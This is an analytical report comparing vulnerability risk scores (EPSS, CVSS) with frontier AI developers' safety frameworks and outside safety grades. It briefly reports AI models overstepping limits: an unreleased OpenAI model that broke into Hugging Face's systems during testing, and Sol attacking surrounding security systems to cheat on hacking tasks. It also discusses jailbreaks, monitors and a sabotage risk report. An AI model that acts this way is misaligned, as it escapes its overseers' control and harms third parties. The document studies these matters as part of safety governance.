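Patching 15% of flaws at random would cover 15% of the exploited ones. The severity score (CVSS) does better than that, and the probability score (EPSS) does far better. To cover the same share of exploited flaws in the version 3 comparison, a team following CVSS would patch about 110,000 flaws, while a team following EPSS would patch just under 14,000. Nearly half of the EPSS team's patches would fix a flaw that attackers tried to use that month, compared with 6% of the CVSS team's.

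The advantage of EPSS over CVSS was smaller in the early research. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) reports that patching flaws rated CVSS 8 or above covered 49% of exploited flaws and took 1,652 patches, while EPSS reached the same coverage with 738. The newest version, EPSS 5, came out in June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scores 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

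### A fixed budget and thousands of ties

The developers of EPSS produced all of those comparisons. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran an independent test with a different record of attacks, the catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) that the US government's cybersecurity agency maintains. They reconstructed each flaw's scores from 30 days after its publication, used each score to select 5% of the flaws, and counted how many of those entered the catalogue in the next 180 days.

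| Flaws published | Number chosen | Later in the catalogue | Chosen by CVSS (range with other tie-breaks) | Chosen by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 (3 to 9) | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 (1 to 5) | 3 |

EPSS clearly did better in the first period. The second period had too few cases to tell which score was better. Both scores did better than random selection, which would find two flaws on average in the first period and fewer than one in the second, but more than half of the flaws that mattered were on neither list.

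The ranges in the table come from range compression. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws tied at a severity of 9.8 for the last 1,678 places, so CVSS determined only 241 of the 1,919 choices. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by choosing the flaws published earliest, so in the 2026 group they chose no flaw with a severity of 9.8 published after 11 February, however dangerous it was. A security team that patches from the top of a severity list also has a tie-breaking rule, even if it is only the order in which its software displays the flaws.

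Severity scores also depend on who assigns them. A week after publication, one flaw was on the CVSS list because an outside provider had scored its severity at 9.9. By day 30 the US government's vulnerability database had rated it 8.8, and it dropped off the list. Over the same three weeks its EPSS score rose from 0.035 to 0.638, and the flaw entered the catalogue in March 2026. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users in which assessors disagreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings.

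### What counts as an exploited flaw

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, judge EPSS much more harshly. Of the 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalogue, only 19.9% had ever reached an EPSS score of 0.5 before entering it, and 22.4% had no score before then.

The 50% threshold is a poor test of a ranking, because few flaws face a 50% chance of attack in a given month, and a team with limited time wants to know which flaws are most likely to be attacked. In the example above, a score of 0.035 was enough to place a flaw in the top 5%. The missing scores are a more serious problem, because no ranking can help with a flaw that attackers use before anyone has scored it. This is consistent with the figures from Martinuz and Ceravolo, whose 2025 group had 92 flaws already in the catalogue by day 30, more than twice as many as entered it in the following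 180 days.

Koscinski and colleagues also studied 600 flaws in Microsoft products, of which 13 were in the catalogue. Twelve of the 13 had a CVSS score of at least 7, but so did more than half of all 600 flaws. Nine of the 13 had an EPSS score below 0.1 and three had no EPSS score, so a team patching only flaws that scored above 0.1 would have missed nearly all of the 13.

The same study tested SSVC, a decision tree that recommends an action, from "track" to "act", instead of giving a number. It recommended "act" for all 13 exploited flaws when the researchers assumed that the affected systems were vital to the organisation, and for none when they assumed low importance. An attack on an unimportant machine may well deserve less urgency, although Koscinski and colleagues count this variation against the method. CVSS base scores and EPSS both leave out how much a particular organisation would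 lose.

These studies disagree partly because they use different records of attacks. EPSS's developers count any attempt that their sensors detect, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. By that count, attackers targeted almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022. The KEV catalogue then listed 866 flaws, and Jacobs and colleagues found that patching all of them would have covered only 5.9% of the targeted ones. Both records are incomplete, because the catalogue can omit flaws that attackers use and the sensors detect only attacks they are programmed to recognise.

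EPSS's developers train and test it on data from these sensors, so an attack that the sensors miss counts as no attack in both training and testing. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors are poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices, cars and industrial equipment. Hellsten and colleagues compared scores on a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers struck in 2015, and found very low EPSS scores for substation equipment. They attribute these scores to criminals having little to gain from attacking the equipment, but a shortage of sensors could also produce them. Under either explanation, the low scores would not reassure a grid operator worried about a hostile state.

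Outsiders can't easily investigate EPSS because its data and code are private. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, objects that EPSS is "open" only in the sense that anyone can attend meetings and question the handful of people with access. Attackers might also respond to the scores by exploiting low-ranked flaws. Jacobs and colleagues had seen no evidence of this in 2023, when fewer defenders relied on EPSS.

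### Why AI risk scores are harder to check

Security records let researchers compare risk scores with what attackers did, whereas laboratory tasks use a correct answer worked out in advance. This comparison exposed problems that a simplified task would have left out, such as thousands of tied scores and flaws that attackers used before anyone had scored them. The developers of EPSS also used feedback to improve it. Their sensors now record attacks on about 12,000 different flaws every month, so they can find out within weeks whether a new version is better.

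An organisation that estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe gets almost no such feedback. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% if the true risk were 1% a year, and about 60% if it were 5%. Such a decade would therefore do little to show which estimate was right. Common, minor incidents could supply more data, but a model trained on them might underestimate the risk of rare attacks by unusual attackers, as EPSS may do for power grids.

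Because EPSS's developers count failed attempts to exploit a vulnerability, they can keep learning about attackers even when most targets have installed the patch. An AI developer that counted only successful misuse would have less and less data as its safeguards improved, so it should count blocked attempts too. It would still miss attempts that its filters didn't recognise.

Even excellent attack forecasts would be less useful to an AI developer deciding where to spend than to a security team, because a misuse filter or monitor, unlike a patch, usually removes only part of a risk.

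## How AI developers score risk before and after safeguards

Developers can find out how much risk a set of safeguards removes by scoring the risk with and without them. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to do this for its most capable models (OpenAI, 2023). Its Preparedness Framework also tied the scores to decisions about whether to release a model or train it further.

### The 2023 scorecard

OpenAI planned to score models in four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (acting, copying itself or doing AI research without human help) and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Each category was to be rated low, medium, high or critical. For CBRN, a low-risk model was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and a medium-risk model helped existing experts create a known threat. A high-risk model let people with basic training, such as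 an introductory university biology course, create a known threat, and a critical-risk model let anyone do so. A model could also reach the top two levels in other ways, such as by helping an expert invent a new threat.

These levels, which OpenAI called risk levels, describe only what an AI model can do. They leave out how many people would try to misuse it, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, all of which the model of ransomware attacks in the section on expert estimates had to include. The distances between the levels are also unknown, and OpenAI called its estimates of them speculative.

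OpenAI planned to give each risk category two scores. For the pre-mitigation score, it would test the model without safeguards, including versions trained specifically for the misuse in question, to approximate the worst case. For the post-mitigation score, it would run the same tests with the safeguards in place. The post-mitigation score determined what OpenAI could do next.

| Post-mitigation score | Release the model? | Develop it further? |
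|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes |
| Critical | No | Only to make it safer |

If the pre-mitigation score reached "high", OpenAI would tighten security against theft of the model. The pre-mitigation score is the right one for this decision because a thief could bypass the safeguards.

Under these rules, safeguards affected the decision only if they lowered a score from high to medium or from critical to high. Lowering a score from medium to low did not affect the decision, and neither did making a high-risk model much safer if its score stayed high.

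The tests also couldn't measure some of the safeguards that OpenAI listed. For example, OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted users might bring its post-mitigation score back down to medium. But this restriction doesn't change the model's answers to test questions, so the assessors would have had to judge how much to lower the score for it.

### What o3-mini's card reveals

The web version of OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* includes a scorecard for the model, which OpenAI released in January 2025. OpenAI rated o3-mini medium risk for CBRN, persuasion and autonomy, and low risk for cybersecurity. The overall rating is medium, the same as the highest category rating.

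The page gives only one rating per category, so a reader can't compare the scores before and after safeguards. The accompanying text attributes the ratings to the pre-mitigation model, while the rules on the same page apply to post-mitigation scores. If the model was already rated medium without safeguards, it met the condition for release without them. OpenAI could have released the model whether the safeguards lowered some ratings to low or had no effect on any of them.

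The card does give some information about the size of the danger. According to OpenAI, o3-mini was its first model to be rated medium for autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering. It still did badly on tests of real-world machine-learning research, which it would have needed to pass to be rated high. Readers could have seen the models' ratings rise by comparing successive cards.

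Even complete scores from before and after safeguards would not show how much each safeguard contributed. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers and bans suspicious accounts, and the risk score falls from high to medium. The refusal training may have caused the entire drop. To find out, the developer would have to test the model with different safeguards switched off. Three safeguards give eight combinations, but the most important tests are of the current set with one safeguard removed, or with one safeguard under consideration added.

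A joint score does have one advantage over grading each control separately, which is that overlapping controls get no extra credit.

### Two thresholds and a report on safeguards

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is a fair description of the old rules, under which both levels led to the same decision. But dropping them makes range compression worse, because o3-mini and a model only slightly short of the High threshold would now both count as below High. The detail may survive in the Capabilities Reports, the new name for the scorecard according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

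The two remaining levels are capability thresholds. A model reaches High if its abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if they open an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical one during development as well. The categories are now biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework because it did not fit this definition of severe harm.

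OpenAI also changed how it assesses safeguards. In the change log, it calls its old approach of repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post about the new version, gives as a reason that safeguards usually work when somebody asks a dangerous question directly, but users can get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat them. If a model refuses 98 of 100 test questions, but an attacker can find a jailbreak in an afternoon that makes it answer 80 of them, its post-mitigation score makes it look harmless because the score only measures how it responds to attackers who don't try a jailbreak.

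Under the new procedure, the team first identifies how a particular release could lead to severe harm. For each way, it chooses safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the minimum result each must reach. The team then compiles a Safeguards Report, which includes an assessment of the residual risk. Safeguards therefore now get their own absolute scores, separate from the model's capability rating.

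Some of the suggested measures are on ratio scales, including the share of harmful activity that a monitor detects, how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak, and how often testers can create accounts without detection for a given amount of resources. A team could use these measures to compare a control before and after an upgrade. For example, cutting the average time to fix a jailbreak from ten days to two would shorten the exposure by 80%.

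These figures still measure how good a control is. To work out how much risk the faster fixes remove, the team also needs to know how many attackers would use a jailbreak during those eight days and what they would do with it. Somebody has to consider this for the required assessment of residual risk, but OpenAI does not ask for a number.

### How small is small enough?

In the last step, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group can recommend release or ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards. The company's leadership makes the decision, with or without the group's advice, and the board can reverse it.

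OpenAI does not say what probability of severe harm would be small enough. According to the forum post, the framework gives no level of assurance, and "sufficiently minimizing" the risk is a weak commitment because it would be the right standard for any dangerous ability. An outside review of twelve developers, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise found commitments too vague to predict what companies would do.

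A pass or fail verdict is a two-level ordinal scale, so very different levels of risk can get the same verdict. If the committee privately tolerated a 1% yearly chance of severe harm, safeguards that left a 0.9% chance and safeguards that left a 0.01% chance would both pass.

The standard is also partly comparative. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI discusses this under the term "marginal risk", the risk added to what already exists in the world, which differs from the marginal value of a control.

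This clause is based on a sensible calculation, though Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. Suppose 1,000 attackers want a model's help, and a safeguard stops 900 of them. If a rival then offers an equally capable model without protection, and 800 of the 900 switch to it, the safeguard keeps only 100 people from getting help. This is the problem of attackers changing route, where the second route is another company's model. A developer that ignored it would overestimate how much its safeguards reduce risk.

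This clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others. If the rival's safeguards stop 20% of attackers, OpenAI could cut its own from 90% to 21% and still be the more protective of the two. The main limit on such cuts is therefore the condition about overall risk, which depends on what the company considers meaningful. The clause also has no rule for restoring the old requirements if the rival fixes its model, even though OpenAI's safeguards would then be worth as much as before. The forum post is more favourable to this clause than to most of the framework. It expresses doubt that OpenAI would stay more protective than a rival, but prefers a promise to announce the change and share evidence to the alternative.

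Rivals can affect ordinary decisions too, because the advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards suffice. The same safeguards on the same model could therefore pass one year and fail another if that baseline changed.

### Astra reaches the top level

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk, according to Coulton (*OpenAI*, 2025). It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra.

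OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far beyond the test a model's abilities go, and OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this evidence together rather than calculating the rating from test scores.

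In the same post, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for the model to be released. This was 25 days after the first warning. Astra's capability rating had risen to the top of the scale, and it could still pass on residual risk only because OpenAI now assesses the two separately. The 2023 rules would have required a post-mitigation score of medium.

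OpenAI's handling of Astra did not match its 2025 framework exactly. OpenAI had committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued some work that did. The new requirements were arguably the safeguards it had promised to specify, but OpenAI rated Astra Critical and approved its safeguards before updating the framework.

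Astra's rating, Critical, is also the highest on the scale. A later model with twice Astra's skill at hacking would get the same rating, just as a $50 billion blowout fell into the same cost level as a $25 million one.

### Reading the figures on Astra's safeguards

OpenAI's published results for individual safeguards include jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a relative reduction of about four fifths. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried five times would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once with Sol and a 36% chance with Astra.

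This large improvement in a control doesn't mean that Astra carries less risk than Sol. Astra is better at hacking, so each request that gets through could do more damage. If each did five times as much, that would slightly outweigh the better refusals, since 5 × 8.5% is 42.5%. The 8.5% figure also covers only the model's refusals. OpenAI uses classifiers to catch dangerous requests and looks for abuse afterwards, but it gave no combined rate for attacks that get past all of these safeguards.

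In another evaluation, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI did not say in the post how many tests it ran. If Astra made no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level.

OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its new monitoring of training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators.

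Suppose a developer spends $10 million on computing for the monitored activity, so that monitoring costs $2 million, and severe harm would cost $200 billion. Monitoring would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of severe harm by one in 100,000. But with a loss that large, almost any safeguard would pay for itself by someone's estimate. Choosing between monitoring and, say, better isolation of test environments requires an estimate of how much each would lower the probability, and OpenAI has not published one.

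### Monitoring the workloads that look riskiest

During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist said nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated its abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Before then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, such as its largest training runs and its own staff's use of new models. The ranking depended on estimates of the models' abilities, and at least one estimate was badly wrong. A workload scored too low gets no protection and produces little evidence that would correct the score.

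OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It now spends money monitoring some harmless workloads, but it no longer relies on ranking workloads correctly by risk. Someone still has to judge whether a new model is at least as capable as Sol.

### From a scorecard to a safety case

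By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also announced that it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the document dates from 2023. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing stricter safety and security requirements.

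A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wants to apply the idea to training as well, although it calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

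The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the procedure for reviewing a training run. The documentation covers training the model to behave well, isolating it and monitoring it. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

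A written argument can include information that a level can't. For example, if it names the assumptions behind each claim, readers can see when two safeguards depend on the same one, which they couldn't learn from two good scores. It can also identify the weakest step, which suggests where to spend next. But the final decision is again yes or no, and a persuasive argument for one training run doesn't rank the safeguards that the company could buy for the next. OpenAI was still introducing these procedures when it published them, so there is no record yet of how they perform.

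OpenAI seems not to have published a third version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements. This companion document names the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, organises safeguards by the stages of a model's life, from research to use by the company's staff and then by the public.

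OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each of a series of agreed thresholds. If rivals accepted them, OpenAI would have less reason to use the clause that lets it lower its own requirements when rivals don't protect their models. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

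### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic based its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels, which it modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each AI Safety Level stands for a set of precautions, just as a biosafety level stands for the precautions staff take with a microbe. In the policy's 2024 and 2025 versions, Anthropic first checked whether a model had reached a capability threshold and then applied the matching level of protection against misuse and theft. OpenAI acknowledges that its pairs of reports, one on capabilities and one on safeguards, parallel Anthropic's.

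In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed it. OpenAI gave the same reasoning in its first announcement about Astra. Both companies acted on the possibility that a model had crossed a threshold, which makes sense when testing takes weeks and having too few safeguards would be much worse than having too many.

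Since version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic has put more weight on regular risk reports. These describe a model's abilities, how it could cause harm and the safeguards in place, and assess the overall risk that remains. An early report of this kind, on the risk that a model would sabotage its developer's work, rated that risk as very low but not negligible. Such a rating is closer to a residual risk score than a safety level is, but readers have to guess how much risk the words stand for.

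Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Tests have a lower alert threshold, which should give the company time to prepare a response before a model reaches the critical level. The framework also recommends a level of security against theft for each critical capability and requires a safety case for release.

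| Developer | What gets a level | Format | Treatment of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilities in three categories | Two thresholds, High and Critical | A measure and a minimum for each safeguard, then one verdict on the whole set |
| Anthropic | The protection that a model's abilities call for | Numbered safety levels, later also risk reports in prose | An argument that the safeguards together are adequate |
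| Google DeepMind | Abilities in each area of risk | Critical levels with earlier alerts | Separate levels for security, and a safety case for release |

All three companies score in absolute levels, and their policies don't average or multiply those levels, so they avoid the worst arithmetic problems of risk matrices. All three consider safeguards separately from abilities, but none appears to require an estimate of how much risk each safeguard removes or how much the next improvement would remove.

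### Alarms and budgets

A defender of these policies could reply that nobody designed them to divide a budget. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the three companies' policies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that they set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are insufficient. A two-level score could serve that purpose without showing which safeguards need improvement.

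A company with only a few possible responses needs only enough levels to choose between them, so range compression, which puts risks of different sizes in the same level, does not harm that choice. A threshold set in advance also makes it harder for managers to decide, as a launch date approaches, that a dangerous ability is acceptable after all. Outsiders can check levels more easily than estimates of expected loss, particularly where experts' estimates can differ tenfold.

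Astra offers some evidence that the Critical threshold prompts developers to act. OpenAI explicitly linked several steps to the possible Critical rating, including stricter security for Astra, a pause in Astra work that didn't meet the stricter security requirements, and monitoring of all Astra's tool use. These measures were expensive and delayed research. The two-week training pause can't be attributed to the threshold because it followed the Hugging Face incident. It is also hard to know what OpenAI would have done without the framework, since a model that breaks out of browsers might have alarmed the company anyway.

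Critics say thresholds concentrate effort around the cutoff. Two models' abilities may differ by less than the error in the tests, yet one may score just above the High threshold and the other just below. OpenAI must provide safeguards against severe harm for the higher-scoring model but not for the other, although spending the same money on the lower-scoring model might reduce risk more if more people use it. OpenAI also gets no credit for improving the higher-scoring model's safeguards once a committee has judged them sufficient. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, warns that such requirements can become boxes to tick.

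So far this argument rests on incentives. The experiments on coloured matrices found only preliminary signs of a boundary-crossing effect, and those were in volunteers. OpenAI's frameworks and announcements provide no direct evidence that the effect occurs at the company, because they don't break down spending by safeguard or by model. The little they show about ratings suggests the opposite. A company trying to stay below a boundary would be unlikely to plan for High before its models had clearly reached it, or to announce that it couldn't rule out Critical after a few days of tests.

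Researchers could test the charge by looking for bunching, a suspicious excess of models scoring just below the level that triggers safeguards. Economists use the same method to check whether reported incomes pile up just below a tax threshold. The test needs many models and published scores, but there was only one model to examine at the Critical level when OpenAI announced Astra's rating. Records of safety spending before and after a model passed a threshold would be more informative, especially if they showed whether work on the safeguards continued after the committee approved them.

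## Outside grades and rankings of AI developers and their safeguards

Outsiders rarely learn what a developer spends on each safeguard, but they can read its policies and test its models. Several organisations publish scores based on what they find. Some grade the companies, mostly from documents, and others measure how often the models misbehave.

### Report cards for nine companies

Seven outside experts gave letter grades to nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Staff at the institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from results on public safety tests to the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five of the companies also answered a survey.

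Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter grade per domain. They judged the companies against a fixed standard, so all nine could have earned an A. Each reviewer also decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for A+ down to 0 for F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains with equal weight. The table includes scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

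| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade | Best domain grade | Existential safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
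| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

Anthropic came first with a C+, a grade that a forced ranking would have hidden. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) introduces Anthropic as the world's safest AI company according to independent experts, and gives the grade only later. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would know Anthropic's rank but not how poorly the reviewers rated the whole field.

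Some grades are relative by design. In the *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* from MLCommons, an industry consortium, a good grade means that a system appears to present no more risk than a reference group of currently accessible models. MLCommons warns that this doesn't make the system risk free. If the reference models were all dangerous, a dangerous system could still get a good grade.

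The institute's letter grades have the same border problem as coloured matrices. The overall grades are consistent with rounding scores down to the nearest grade. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between editions and its grade dropped from C+ to C, while Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and its grade stayed at C. (One passage in the 2026 report still gives OpenAI a C+.) Every score below 0.7 is an F, so xAI and Mistral get the same grade even though xAI's score is about twice Mistral's.

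The decimal scores suggest more precision than seven people's opinions can provide. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, even though the two have the same letter grade in five domains and Alibaba Cloud has the higher grade in the sixth, Governance and Accountability. The order must come from differences in the averages that the letters don't show. If four reviewers graded a domain, one of them could raise a company's overall score by slightly more than 0.01 by changing a C to a C+.

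### Good grades that cover for bad ones

The institute's Existential Safety domain covers how prepared a company is to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in this domain, and the reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy.

The average allows a high grade in one domain to make up for a low grade in another. Raising Anthropic's grade for Information Sharing from B+ to A+ would add 0.17 to its overall score, and so would raising its grade for Existential Safety from D+ to C+. But an excellent disclosure record won't make up for losing control of a very capable system. The budget experiments raised a similar issue, because someone who has to survive every danger can't add up the chances of surviving each one.

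Reporting each company's lowest domain grade would stop high grades from offsetting low ones, but six of the nine companies would then get an F, and the grades would not distinguish Meta from Mistral. Printing the domain grades next to the average, as the institute does, is probably the best compromise.

An average can also stay nearly the same when the grades behind it change. Between December and July, Anthropic's overall score changed by 0.01, although all six of its domain grades changed. Its grade fell from B to C+ in Risk Assessment and from A- to B+ in Information Sharing, and rose by one step in the other four domains. A reader following only the overall score would have missed the fall in Risk Assessment, which covers how thoroughly a company tests its models for danger. Some of these changes may reflect changes in the grading rather than in the company, because the panel gained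 a member between editions and the Current Harms domain gained two indicators.

Strong results can also hide weak ones within a domain. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Krishan reports that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how its system had been used. Military use is one of nine indicators in Current Harms, and four of the nine are test results. Anthropic's B- was still the highest grade in that domain.

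### From a sentence in a policy to 41%

SaferAI, the non-profit behind the cyberattack models described earlier, graded only what companies commit to in their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies on 65 criteria. The researchers scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. They weighted the criteria by importance within each of four dimensions and weighted the dimensions equally.

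One criterion covers risk modelling, or working out how a danger could lead to harm. Meta's framework describes using "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios" for each catastrophe Meta wants to prevent, and gives examples such as an AI system carrying out an entire attack on a well-protected corporate network. One researcher compared passages like these with a checklist and proposed scores, which two others reviewed for consistency across companies. Meta scored 41%, the highest of the twelve companies on this criterion. Since 41 isn't one of the seven permitted scores, it must combine several smaller judgements.

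Every company lost marks for not publishing the probability or severity of its scenarios, and none scored above 10% for using the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to update its risk models. Meta scored only 23% on the risk identification dimension, partly because it, like every other company, scored no more than 10% for looking for unfamiliar kinds of risk. Its overall score was 21%.

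Anthropic and OpenAI led with 34% and 33%, and the median was 18%. As in the institute's index, the top-ranked company scored poorly in absolute terms. SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, using practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed risk for decades. It also calculated a more attainable target of 54%, which a company would score by copying the best existing commitment on every criterion.

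These percentages measure written commitments, and SaferAI acknowledges that it didn't assess their quality. A company could earn marks for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything. It could also earn marks for promises it later broke. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. A company with excellent but undocumented practices would score too low.

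This narrower focus helps explain why SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the institute's reviewers placed it well below. SaferAI gave less credit for optional wording, such as promises to update something "if deemed necessary", and Google DeepMind's framework contains more of it. The two assessments are not fully independent. For the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third. It discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind G42's scores.

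### The same marks under other weights

SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, which is reasonable, but so are other choices. Someone mainly interested in safeguards might double the weight of risk treatment, the dimension that covers them. Someone else might argue that a company can't choose safeguards well until it understands its risks, and double the weights of risk identification and risk analysis. This table shows the overall scores recalculated from the published dimension scores.

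| Company | Equal weights, as published | Risk treatment doubled | Identification and analysis doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 35.6% (1st) | 30.7% (2nd) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 34.2% (2nd) | 32.2% (1st) |
| G42 | 24% (3rd) | 24.2% (3rd) | 22.0% (4th) |
| Meta | 21% (4th) | 21.0% (5th) | 22.5% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (5th) | 21.8% (4th) | 20.8% (5th) |
| xAI | 16% (joint 8th) | 13.8% (9th) | 17.8% (6th) |

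The last column has a different developer in first place. Anthropic's lead depends largely on risk governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%, while OpenAI scored higher on identification and analysis. The published dimension scores are rounded to whole percentages, which could explain the swaps among G42, Meta and Google DeepMind but not the larger moves by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

xAI moves so much because its scores are uneven. It scored 22% for identification, the same as Google DeepMind, and 5% for treatment, the lowest of all twelve companies. Its overall 16% matches that of Nvidia, whose four scores run only from 11% to 23%. A customer comparing the two totals would have no idea that one company had committed to almost nothing in the dimension that covers safeguards.

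Other parts of the ranking don't depend on the weights. OpenAI outscored nine of the other eleven companies in every dimension, so no weighting can put any of those nine above it. Anthropic likewise outscored G42 in all four dimensions. A publisher could report these comparisons separately from those that depend on its choice of weights, such as which company ranks first.

First place in the institute's ranking depends less on how the domains are weighted. Anthropic had the highest letter grade, or shared it, in all six domains. OpenAI scored slightly higher in Risk Assessment, where both got a C+, so it would overtake Anthropic only if that domain carried nearly all the weight.

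### Counting failures

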